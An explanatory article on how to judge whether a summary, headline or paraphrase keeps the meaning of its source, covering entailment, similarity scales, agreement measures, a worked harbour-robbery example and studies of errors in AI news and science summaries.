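# Judging whether a reworded claim keeps the meaning of its source

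## What is being judged when a claim is reworded

A summary, headline or paraphrase restates another text in new words, and someone has to decide whether the new wording keeps the original meaning. Editors and fact-checkers do this by eye. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have defined standard tasks for it, collected human judgments on those tasks and built programs to imitate the judgments. The judge compares a claim, which is the reworded statement, with its source, which is the text whose content the judge takes as given.

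Take this invented news sentence as the source:

> Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it.

Asking whether a reworded claim means the same as its source involves several questions, and two careful readers can give opposite answers just because each has answered a different one.

### What a reader would conclude

Most of the questions depend on entailment. One text entails another if a person who accepts the first would conclude that the second is true. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini define it in roughly this way in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), which came out of a contest for entailment-recognising programs and is associated with PASCAL, a research network. Their standard is what people would typically infer, given an ordinary command of the language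 and ordinary background knowledge. Logicians use a stricter standard, which requires the second text to be true in every possible situation where the first is. In one of the contest's examples, the first text reports that a cardinal was killed in a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993, and the second says that he died in 1993. The organisers marked the pair as an entailment, although in theory he could have survived until 1994.

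*The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) lists the working rules for the third contest. The first text must entail the second, but the second need not entail the first. All of the second text must follow, so a single unsupported detail makes the answer "no". A very probable inference counts as a "yes". Annotators may assume common knowledge, for instance that a country's prime minister is also its citizen. In one news example, as in the harbour sentence, the answer depends on the word "may". The text reports that the Italian parliament *may* approve a law letting the exiled royal family's descendants return, so it does not entail "Italian royal family returns home".

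Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, give the idea a logical form. Write $\phi_T$ for the meaning of the first text, $\phi_H$ for the meaning of the second, and $B$ for the background knowledge that all users of the language share. The first text entails the second if

$$(\phi_T \land B) \models \phi_H,$$

that is, if the second must be true whenever the first text and the background knowledge both are. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" only because $B$ contains the rule that whatever a person paints is that person's work. The rule does not run backwards, since a work may also be a symphony. The formula is tidy, but it leaves open how much $B$ may contain, and a good many arguments about whether a source supports a claim are really arguments about $B$.

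### Three questions and four rewordings

Two texts that entail each other are paraphrases, at least approximately. In practice, the entailment need not be strict. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis accept "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" as a paraphrase of a sentence stating that the firm constructed it, although the bridge might still be unfinished. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) also starts from approximate equivalence rather than strict two-way inference.

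A claim is factually consistent if the source supports everything in it. This requires entailment in only one direction, from source to claim. Many papers call this faithfulness, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that researchers use several terms for the same phenomenon. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a strict version in its instructions for a language model judge. Each factual claim in a summary sentence must have direct support or follow trivially, changes of style do not matter, and a doubtful sentence fails.

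One judgment is how similar the two texts are in meaning, commonly graded from 0 (nothing in common) to 5 (nearly identical content). *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes a public contest on this task and lists semantic search, translation and the grading of short answers among the task's uses. The grade does not depend on which text is the source, and no point on the scale marks where a claim stops being supported.

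Four rewordings of the harbour sentence show how the answers come apart. The similarity column gives rough impressions, not measured scores.

| Rewording | Entail each other? | Source supports it? | How alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the five men taken into custody after the port heist, a pair possibly had a hand in preparing it, according to police on Tuesday. | Yes, nearly | Yes | Very |
| Police said two men arrested after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it. | No | Yes | Very |
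| Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery had helped to plan it. | No | No | Very |
| There has been a robbery at the harbour. | No | Yes | Slightly |

The shortened version, "Police said two men arrested after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it", is a true omission. It drops the day and the total number of arrests and changes nothing else. Anyone who accepts the source will accept it, but it is not a full paraphrase because readers can't recover "Tuesday" or "five" from it. Shortened news sentences are often like this. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis cite a sentence saying that a mother superior would attend a hearing on Friday, which a human editor shortened to say only that she would attend. Annotation rules for summaries generally allow such cuts. Under the rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across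 Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence is still consistent if it leaves out all the specific details.

The "had helped" version fails, even though it keeps every detail, because it turns a possibility into a fact. If police said that the men had helped, most readers would accept that they may have, so any entailment here runs from the claim to the source. Support requires the source to entail the claim. The bare report of a robbery passes, even though it leaves out almost everything else in the source.

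Human annotators separate the questions too, though less cleanly than the definitions suggest. Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019), in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, had ten crowdworkers judge each of 520 sentence pairs on each relation in a separate task. The full results, which the thesis *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reprints, only partly fit the textbook definition of paraphrase as two-way entailment. Of the pairs that a clear majority called paraphrases, 64% had entailment in both directions, 28% in one direction only, and 8% in neither. Of the pairs with two-way entailment, 94% were also paraphrases. For paraphrase, the workers only had to decide whether two sentences meant *approximately* the same, and they evidently interpreted that loosely.

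In one pair from the 8%, one sentence is about girls around the world having a "higher chance" of a good school education, and the other is "Girls get a good school education everywhere." Most workers called these paraphrases and gave them an average similarity of 4.7 out of 5. But a higher chance of a good education doesn't guarantee one, and most workers also saw no entailment in either direction. A pair about the overrated importance of technology in education had entailment both ways but scored only 2.8 for similarity. So anyone who asks a colleague "is this about the same?" and takes a yes as proof that the source supports the claim will miss some overstatements.

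On average, the similarity grades did line up with the other labels, at 3.89 for two-way entailment, 3.21 for one-way and 1.45 for contradictions. But the sentences were short general statements about education, technology and language, and Gold and colleagues built the pairs to share few words. A news sentence with one altered word is much harder to judge with a similarity grade. *One Model to Rule them all* (2017) makes the general point that a single similarity score doesn't account for features such as negation, which is a reason to use similarity alongside entailment rather than instead of it.

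### Supported by the source, or true

Factual correctness is a separate question from these. It is whether the claim is true, which depends on the world rather than on the source. Suppose a newspaper prints, "Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery, both dock workers, may have helped to plan it." If both men do work at the docks, the claim is factually correct but factually inconsistent with its source, because the source doesn't mention their jobs.

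This happens constantly in real summaries. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the case of a BBC article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", which a summarising program expanded to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were right, and neither was in the article. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 machine-written summaries. The article supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. (The remainder misused something that was in the article.)

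*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) had found a much higher error rate on articles from the same BBC collection, with over 90% of the material that programs added from outside the article being wrong. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as factual only if all three annotators judged it so, and one false name was enough to make it fail, whereas Cao and colleagues scored each item separately and tested a later program. Neither figure supports the assumption that an unsupported detail is probably true.

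Human writers also add details. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, all three annotators marked at least one unsupported word in 76.9% of the summaries written by BBC journalists. This is partly because each "summary" in the collection is the article's own opening sentence, and the rest of the article need not repeat its details. Still, whether human or machine summaries score higher can depend on what they are checked against. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human summaries beat machine ones by 0.04 to 0.13 on average when four automatic methods checked them against outside knowledge. Earlier studies that checked against the source alone had favoured the machine summaries.

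A reworded claim can also be faithful to its source but false. If the police were wrong and neither man had anything to do with the plan, the shortened version still reports the source faithfully. Under the rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a summary that corrects a false claim in its document without saying so is not faithful to that document, even if the correction helps the reader.

Some claims fall in between because they need a little outside knowledge. For example, a golf article says that Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Only readers who know that Masters winners receive a green jacket will see this as a paraphrase rather than an addition. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate label to claims that follow from the source plus outside knowledge but not from the source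 alone. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences in its dataset received this label. Whether such a sentence passes depends on what belongs in $B$, so a judge has to decide that before looking at the pair.

### Which question a job calls for

A summary should be judged for factual consistency with its source. Two-way entailment is the wrong test because a summary has to leave things out. Coverage, meaning whether the summary left out the right things, is judged separately.

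A headline needs the same one-way test, applied more strictly because many readers will see nothing else. "Two held over harbour robbery may have helped plan it, police say" passes, but it would fail if "may have" were cut, even to save space.

Quotation is stricter than either. The words between quotation marks must match the source exactly. The harbour sentence reports the police's statement in indirect speech, so a writer cannot quote the police directly from it. In an indirect quotation, the part attributed to the speaker should come close to two-way entailment with the source, because readers will hold the speaker to it.

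A duplicate search starts with graded similarity, which is good at narrowing a large collection to a short list of likely matches. The final decision then depends on the purpose. To merge two reports as equivalent, an editor needs each to entail the other. Entailment in one direction is enough to cut a redundant sentence from a summary of several articles. "The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge" points out that such a sentence can be cut if the other sentences already entail it.

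### Kappa, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Research on these judgments often uses three measures. Kappa applies to the human judges, and the other two apply mostly to checkers, which are automatic methods that score or label a claim against its source.

**Kappa** is the agreement between annotators after subtracting what chance alone would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed share of agreements, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two annotators judge ten claims, each marks five as supported, and they agree on eight. Then $p_o = 0.8$, $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and kappa is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Now suppose each marks nine of the ten as supported, but they reject different claims. They still agree on eight, but they disagree on both claims that either of them rejected.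 Now $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and kappa is about $-0.11$, slightly worse than chance.

Giampiccolo and colleagues report average agreement of 87.8% for the third PASCAL contest, on a test set split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". With $p_e$ near 0.5, the formula gives a kappa of about 0.76, close to their published average of 0.75.

**Balanced accuracy** is the mean of two accuracies, one on the claims that kept the meaning and one on those that changed it. Suppose eight of ten claims kept the meaning and two changed it. A checker that approves everything is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is $(100\% + 0\%)/2 = 50\%$, the same as guessing. A checker that approves six of the eight claims that kept the meaning and rejects both that changed it is also right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is $(75\% + 100\%)/2 = 87.5\%$.

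In practice, too, plain accuracy can hide missed errors. When Ding and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3 as a checker, it caught 21.3% of the unfaithful sentences and had a balanced accuracy of 60.4%, which implies that it approved about 99.5% of the faithful ones. Faithful sentences outnumbered unfaithful ones by roughly five to one, so its plain accuracy works out at around 86% even though it missed most of the errors.

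**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to checkers that give a score instead of a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a supported claim, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The supported claim scores higher in three of the four pairings (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

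An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means that the score tends to rank unsupported claims above supported ones. In a made-up example, a similarity score gives 0.93 to the shortened harbour sentence, 0.80 to the full rewrite and 0.98 to the version with "had helped". Both supported claims score lower than the unsupported one, so the AUROC is 0. This pattern is a real risk for scores computed from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent whole sentences.

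## Comparing a rewording with its source element by element

Checking a rewording against its source piece by piece is slower than going by an overall impression of both texts, as most people do, but it is safer because similarity in wording can be misleading. Wahle (2025) gives an example in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but share no words, while removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning.

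### The procedure

The source is again the harbour sentence:

> Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it.

Suppose that a news briefing on Wednesday says, "Five men are in custody. Two of them helped to plan Monday's robbery, police said yesterday."

1. Replace pronouns and relative dates, in both texts, with what they refer to. "Them" means the five men in custody, "yesterday" means Tuesday, and "it" in the source means the robbery.
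2. Split the claim into single statements. There are four here: five men are in custody, the robbery took place on Monday, police made a statement on Tuesday, and police said that two of the men helped to plan the robbery. The last one has to keep "police said". Without it, the judge would be checking a stronger statement that the briefing never made.
3. Find the passage in the source that supports each statement. Nothing in the harbour sentence gives the day of the robbery, so "Monday's" is unsupported unless the rest of the article supplies it.
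4. Compare each statement with its passage. Check the predicate (what happened), the participants and who did what to whom, numbers, time and place, polarity (whether the sentence affirms or denies), certainty, scope (how many people or cases it covers), attribution, and any causal or temporal links. In this briefing "may have helped" has become "helped", which changes the certainty.
5. Test entailment in each direction. If it runs only from source to claim, the claim has left something out. If it runs only from claim to source, the claim says more than the source does.
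6. Decide. One unsupported statement is enough to fail the claim. Write down the words responsible, because they usually show how to repair it. This briefing would pass without "Monday's" and with "may have" restored, provided that "in custody" is a fair substitute for "arrested".

### Twelve rewordings of one sentence

| Rewording | Element changed | Words altered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery helped to plan it. | Certainty | "may have helped" to "helped" | Not supported |
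| Police said on Tuesday that three of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it. | Number | "two" to "three" | Not supported |
| Two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery said on Tuesday that police may have helped to plan it. | Roles | "police" and "two of the five men…" change places | Not supported |
| Two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it. | Attribution | "Police said on Tuesday that" dropped | Not supported, strictly |
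| Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men charged after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it. | Predicate | "arrested" to "charged" | Not supported |
| Police said that two of the five men arrested on Tuesday after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it. | Time | "on Tuesday" moved to the arrests | Not supported |
| Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery did not help to plan it. | Polarity | "may have helped" to "did not help" | Not supported |
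| Police said on Tuesday that the men arrested after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it. | Scope | "two of the five men" to "the men" | Not supported |
| Police said on Tuesday that they had arrested five men after the harbour robbery because two of them may have helped to plan it. | Causal link | "because" added | Not supported |
| Police said on Tuesday that they could not rule out that two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery had helped to plan it. | None (equivalent negation) | "may have" to "could not rule out" | Supported, both directions |
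| Officers announced on Tuesday that the port heist was possibly prepared with assistance from a pair of the five males they had detained in its wake. | None (full rewrite) | Nearly all | Supported, both directions, near enough |
| Police said this week that some of the men arrested after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it. | Precision | "on Tuesday" to "this week", "two of the five" to "some of the" | Supported, source to claim only |

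The role swap uses the same 21 words as the source, but in a different order, so that the police are accused of planning a robbery. The full rewrite keeps the meaning, though it shares only seven of its 26 words with the source.

The claim with "three" fails even though the source doesn't strictly say that the other three men were uninvolved. It goes beyond the source without contradicting it.

The negation passes because of a rule of logic. Write $p$ for "the two men helped to plan the robbery", $\Diamond$ for "possibly" and $\Box$ for "certainly". Then

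$$\Diamond p \equiv \neg \Box \neg p,$$

so saying that they may have helped is the same as saying that it is not certain that they didn't. "Could not rule out" does sound a little less suspicious than "may have", and an editor might prefer the original for that reason. "Did not rule out" would be a worse choice, since it could describe officers who never addressed the question.

Dropping the attribution is the least clear failure in the table. The source supports only that police said this, but the reworded claim states it in the writer's own voice. Many readers would accept the omission because "may" already hedges the accusation. If the claim had also dropped "may have", the newspaper itself would be accusing two men of a crime.

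Annotators of machine summaries sort errors into similar groups, such as the FRANK error types. Programs can automatically make edits of these kinds to train checkers.

### Which changes alter the meaning

Linguists have drawn up paraphrase typologies, which list the kinds of change that turn one sentence into another. Most studies have looked for these changes only in sentence pairs that are paraphrases. *ETPC* (the Extended Typology Paraphrase Corpus), by Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó, also marks them in non-paraphrases. It uses the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, which contains 5,801 pairs of news sentences. Earlier annotators had labelled 3,900 of these pairs as paraphrases and 1,901 as non-paraphrases.

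Of the 27 types in their list, 11 can either keep the meaning or change it. One is replacing a word with another that plays the same part in the sentence. In a story about a ship that was carrying explosives, "cargo" can replace "explosives" without changing the meaning. But in one pair of sentences from the corpus, a man "beat" testicular cancer in the first and "battled" it in the second, and readers learn how it ended only from the first.

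In the non-paraphrases, the annotators found 3,406 changes that altered the meaning, a little under two per pair. Added or deleted material accounted for 52% of these changes and occurred in 65.5% of the pairs. Swapped names, days and similar items made up another 27.5%. Changes from affirmative to negative were rare, and sentences containing a negation were about as common among the paraphrases (13%) as among the non-paraphrases (12%), so checking for an added "not" would have caught very little.

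The mix of harmless changes was similar in paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Identical text made up a larger share of the marks in non-paraphrases (25.0%) than in paraphrases (17.5%), although the non-paraphrase figure comes from only 500 pairs. Kovatchev and colleagues conclude that the few meaning-changing edits mostly decide whether a pair is a paraphrase. Checking a claim against its source therefore requires looking for edits that change the meaning, not just counting differences.

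These proportions do not carry over directly to summaries. The corpus pairs sentences from different news articles, so some additions and deletions occur only because two reporters chose different facts. A deletion that spoils a paraphrase is also often harmless in a summary. The typology lists changes of modal verb (words such as "may" and "must") only among the changes that preserve meaning. Deleting "may" would presumably count as a deletion, so the figures don't show how often a change in certainty alters the meaning.

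The original labels were loose as well. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* explains that the corpus's creators allowed some difference in content because requiring full equivalence would have left only identical sentences. They accepted a pair about the genome of the organism that causes Sudden Oak Death, although one sentence omits that the scientists were American and the other omits that the announcement came on Thursday.

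The annotators, all expert linguists, had the most difficulty deciding which differences were substantial. When three of them marked the meaning-changing edits in the same 180 pairs, their agreement averaged 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They were counted as agreeing only when they chose the same type for exactly the same words.

### Errors in automatic news summaries

In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about a new iPhone feature that used AI to condense and group notifications. As BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* relates, one notification under the BBC's name began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione stood accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, and he had not shot himself. The notification went on to summarise two other stories accurately. In November the same feature had apparently shortened a New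 York Times report to "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. (The BBC could not verify the screenshot independently.)

The first error puts the wrong person in the victim's role, and the second turns an authorised arrest into a completed one, much as "helped" replaces "may have helped". Both also misattribute the claim, because a notification under a publisher's name implies that the publisher reported it. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) argued that handing headlines to a language model without human review was irresponsible. He later added a note, citing the New York Times, that by 16 January 2025 Apple planned to disable the summaries for news notifications.

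A much larger set of cases comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and were not designed to cause errors. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context.

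They found at least one significant issue, meaning something that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers. That figure covers more than distortion of sources. Significant sourcing issues were the most common, at 31%, and included answers with no links at all. Gemini raised that rate, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers. Significant accuracy issues affected 20% of answers, with all four assistants between 18% and 22%. The closest figure to a measure of factual consistency is the 15% of answers with significant inaccuracies, including errors in quotations, among those that referred to the broadcaster's own content as a source. Even this figure includes some facts that were merely out of date.

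Many of the individual errors match rows of the table. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion catalogue, includes these:

- Scope: ChatGPT said that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", which was the figure for the UK alone.
- Attribution: Copilot presented the White House's account of how it calculated tariffs as plain fact, although several economists had refuted it.
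- Speaker: ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair".
- Causal link: Copilot implied that Elon Musk left his post as an adviser to Donald Trump because of the reaction to an alleged Nazi salute, with no evidence for the connection.
- Polarity: Perplexity found nothing about the salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. Finding no supporting passage justifies only "unsupported".

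Two more errors in the main report each come from a single word or phrase. Gemini said a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned their sale and supply, so Gemini's wording made the customer the offender instead of the seller. ChatGPT said Merseyside Police reopened an investigation "following" a man's exoneration, but the cited BBC article said the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's evaluator called the wording unfair to the police because it implies they waited for the court.

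Direct quotations had significant issues in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained them. Justin Trudeau had said of the American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." ChatGPT quoted him as calling them a "stupid trade war", a phrase that several news outlets had already partly attributed to him.

There are signs of improvement. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% in the first round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in the second. But the samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first used mostly paid ones. That should have made the second round harder, but it was also less likely to include fast-moving stories. Rates for individual broadcasters ranged from 26% to 67%, and the EBU thinks differences in how journalists applied the scale probably explain part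 of the spread.

The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures at a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news. The error rates apply to the assistants of mid-2025, which newer models have since replaced.

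### Borderline cases

Headlines often use "held" to mean "arrested", but "held" also implies that the person is still in custody, which may no longer be true when the newspaper appears. If an article reports that five men were arrested and nothing in it suggests that any have been released, "five held" is a fair reading. If the last paragraph says that police released three of them on Tuesday night, "five held" is wrong, and so is a Wednesday briefing that describes all five as "in custody".

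Near-synonyms need more care when they describe someone's judgement of a person. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where its source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster's evaluator thought the difference very relevant. It matters because anyone can prepare, whereas experience comes only with time.

**Rounded numbers** are acceptable if they are true at their own level of precision and nothing in the claim depends on the difference. The EBU's web page for its study rounds 45% to "almost half" and 31% to "a third". Readers can tell from "almost" that the first figure was rounded up, but they can't tell that the second was. This is harmless in a short summary but would mislead someone comparing "a third" with 33% in a later study.

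Some figures only look like roundings of each other. In one non-paraphrase pair that Kovatchev and colleagues reproduce, one sentence has Microsoft shares falling 5 percent before the market opened, and the other has them slipping 4.7 percent in after-hours trading. Rounding 4.7 gives 5, but the prices are \$27.45 and \$27.54, so the sentences report two different moments. Another of their pairs gives the death toll from SARS as having "approached 770" and as "at least 767". For most purposes these are the same number, though strictly neither phrase entails the other, as "at least 767" would also be true of 900.

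Implied causes are harder to settle. In the harbour sentence, police arrested the men *after* the robbery, and nearly every reader will take this to mean *because of* it, so "arrested over the robbery" is a reasonable rewording under the everyday standard of entailment. But "after" doesn't always support a causal reading. In "the minister resigned after the newspaper published the letters", the writer may have chosen "after" because nobody had established the reason.

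Sometimes the dispute is about what a phrase refers to. ChatGPT said that Trump's "tariff escalation" caused a stock market crash in April 2025. Radio-Canada's evaluator objected that the cause was the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April, not the escalation between Washington and its North American partners. On its own, "tariff escalation" could easily cover the April announcement, but in an answer about the dispute with Canada and Mexico, it refers to the wrong event. A reviewer therefore has to complete the first step of the procedure, finding out what each expression refers to, before judging the claim about the cause.

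Other claims match their source only if the reader supplies a fact. Wahle treats "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" as entailing each other in many settings, since the listener can tell which animal the speaker means. A friend who knows the dog can infer either sentence from the other, but a stranger can only infer the second from the first. In news, the missing fact may also be false. Perplexity generated the claim that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years, and the Lithuanian broadcaster's evaluator suspected that it was based on a source's statement that he had *ruled* for 25 years. That inference assumes that whoever rules Russia is its president, but Putin was prime minister for four of those years. Writing the assumed fact as a separate sentence makes errors like this much easier to see.

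### Omissions that mislead

A claim can pass every step and still leave readers with a false belief. Suppose the harbour article continues, "By Wednesday morning, detectives had ruled both men out." The original sentence still accurately reports what police said on Tuesday, but printing it alone on Thursday would make readers suspect two men whom police had already ruled out.

In the EBU's clearest example, ChatGPT told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analysed extreme weather events in 2024". According to the source, researchers had *recorded* 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. That is 86% of the events studied. Readers of ChatGPT's version would calculate 25/219, or 11%, and conclude that climate change rarely makes much difference.

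The EBU classifies this as an omission, but the English translation is also wrong to say that the researchers analysed 219 events. Replacing "analysed" with "recorded" would make the sentence literally true, but it would still suggest 11%.

To catch misleading omissions, the judge can write down what an ordinary reader would conclude from the claim and check that conclusion against the source, as well as the claim itself. The judge can also restore the missing fact and ask whether the reader's conclusion would change. Restoring "Tuesday" to a shortened sentence about a harbour would not change it, but restoring "only 29 had enough data" would.

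A rewording may also omit a relevant fact about the speaker. In an answer about why Zelensky doesn't wear suits, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the American vice-president, JD Vance. Or the rewording may omit one side of an argument, as when Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them.

Short answers are especially likely to leave out needed context. In the EBU study, 14% of all answers had significant problems with context, compared with 23% of Copilot's. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed Copilot's higher rate to its giving the shortest answers of the four assistants. It makes sense to record "supported but misleading" as a separate verdict, because otherwise a judge has to either fail harmless cuts or pass harmful ones.

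### Scientific findings that lose their limits

Cutting "two of the five men" to "two men" is safe because it only weakens the statement. But cutting a restriction from a negative or general statement strengthens it. "Police arrested nobody at the harbour" doesn't support "Police arrested nobody". If a trial found that a drug reduced migraines in women over 60, a summary saying that the drug reduces migraines extends the finding to men, younger women and future patients. Scientific results nearly always come with such restrictions, and writers tend to drop them first when summarizing.

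In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often chatbots exaggerate scientific findings. They analysed 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten language models, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and LLaMA. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives 73% as the maximum rate of inaccurate conclusions, not the average across all the summaries.

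Chatbots told to be accurate were twice as likely to overgeneralise as those asked for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, and testing models specifically for overgeneralisation. Their study dates from early 2025, so its "newer" models are now old, and the trend may not have continued.

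The news release on the study, in Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, says that some chatbots were "nearly five times" more likely to overgeneralise than human summaries. Live Science omits "nearly" and replaces "overgeneralise" with "oversimplify", a word also used in Scimex's headline. Omitting "nearly" is ordinary rounding. The change of verb matters more, because a summary can be very simple without claiming more than the study found.

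PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out that the comparison with humans is also limited, because the human summaries came from experts and may differ from those written for the general public. The result therefore doesn't show that chatbots generalise more than science journalists do.

Whether a broad sentence is an error can depend on who reads it. Scientists often write generics, sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" that don't say how many people or which ones. A summary that copies a generic from its source hasn't changed the claim. But Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, who compared laypeople, scientists and language models in *Generics in science communication* (2025), warn that generics can prompt overgeneralisation when audiences interpret them differently. A doctor may read the statin sentence as a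 statement about averages in certain patients, while a patient may read it as a promise. When the source gives a population and uses the past tense, the safest rewording keeps both: "In this trial, the drug reduced migraines in women over 60."

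## Scales for labelling pairs of sentences

Checking a claim element by element is slow and produces a page of notes, so researchers who need judgments on thousands of pairs usually ask annotators for just one word or number per pair. The scale they choose determines which differences can still be seen in the data.

One way to compare scales is to try the same rewordings on each. The source is still the harbour sentence:

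> Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it.

Four rewordings from the earlier sections will do. The source supports the first two but not the others:

- Full rewrite: "Officers announced on Tuesday that the port heist was possibly prepared with assistance from a pair of the five males they had detained in its wake."
- Short version: leaves out the day and the total number of arrests.
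- "Had helped": has "had helped" in place of "may have helped".
- "Three": has "three" in place of "two".

### A yes or no

*Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* describes how Dolan and Brockett built the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, which dates from 2005. They began with about 13 million sentence pairs from online news articles grouped by story, and kept only those from articles whose author they could identify. Each sentence had to have between 5 and 40 words, and the shorter one had to be at least two-thirds as long as the longer. The two had to share at least three words and differ by at least eight word insertions and deletions. This left 49,375 pairs. A classifier trained on 10,000 hand-labelled pairs then picked out 20,574 likely paraphrases, with its threshold set low to include many near misses. Dolan and Brockett drew the final 5,801 pairs at random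 from these.

The eight-edit rule was meant to exclude trivial variants, such as British and American spellings of the same sentence, but it also excludes most of the rewordings that matter here. Counted in the same way, the "three" version is two edits from the source, the "had helped" version is three, and the short version is five. Only the full rewrite differs enough to be included. The corpus is therefore of little use for judging one-word changes.

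Two raters decided whether each pair was "semantically equivalent", and a third settled disagreements. The raters accepted 67% of the pairs, and Dolan and Brockett call most of those accepted "mostly bidirectional entailments". For example, both raters accepted a pair about Charles Prince succeeding a Mr Weill, although only one of the sentences calls Prince a "longtime confidant". By that standard, the short version of the harbour sentence would surely pass. The "had helped" version might pass or fail, because Dolan and Brockett mostly let each rater decide how much mismatch to allow.

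The raters also saw placeholders instead of several kinds of detail, such as a day marker for "Tuesday" and a money marker for "$10,000". Dolan and Brockett restored the original words before releasing the corpus, so a pair labelled "equivalent" may give two different days or two different sums. If someone had changed "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in the harbour sentence, the raters would have seen the same sentence twice. One published example replaces a woman's age with a marker, so the "three" version might have looked identical too, if the tagging program recognised numbers written as words.

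The raters agreed on 84% of pairs on average, which left roughly 930 for the third rater to decide. If each rater said yes 67% of the time, chance agreement and kappa come out as

$$p_e = 0.67^2 + 0.33^2 \approx 0.56, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.64.$$

The published value is 0.62. The small gap is unsurprising because 67% is the rate after the third rater's votes, and the two original raters' own rates may have differed from it.

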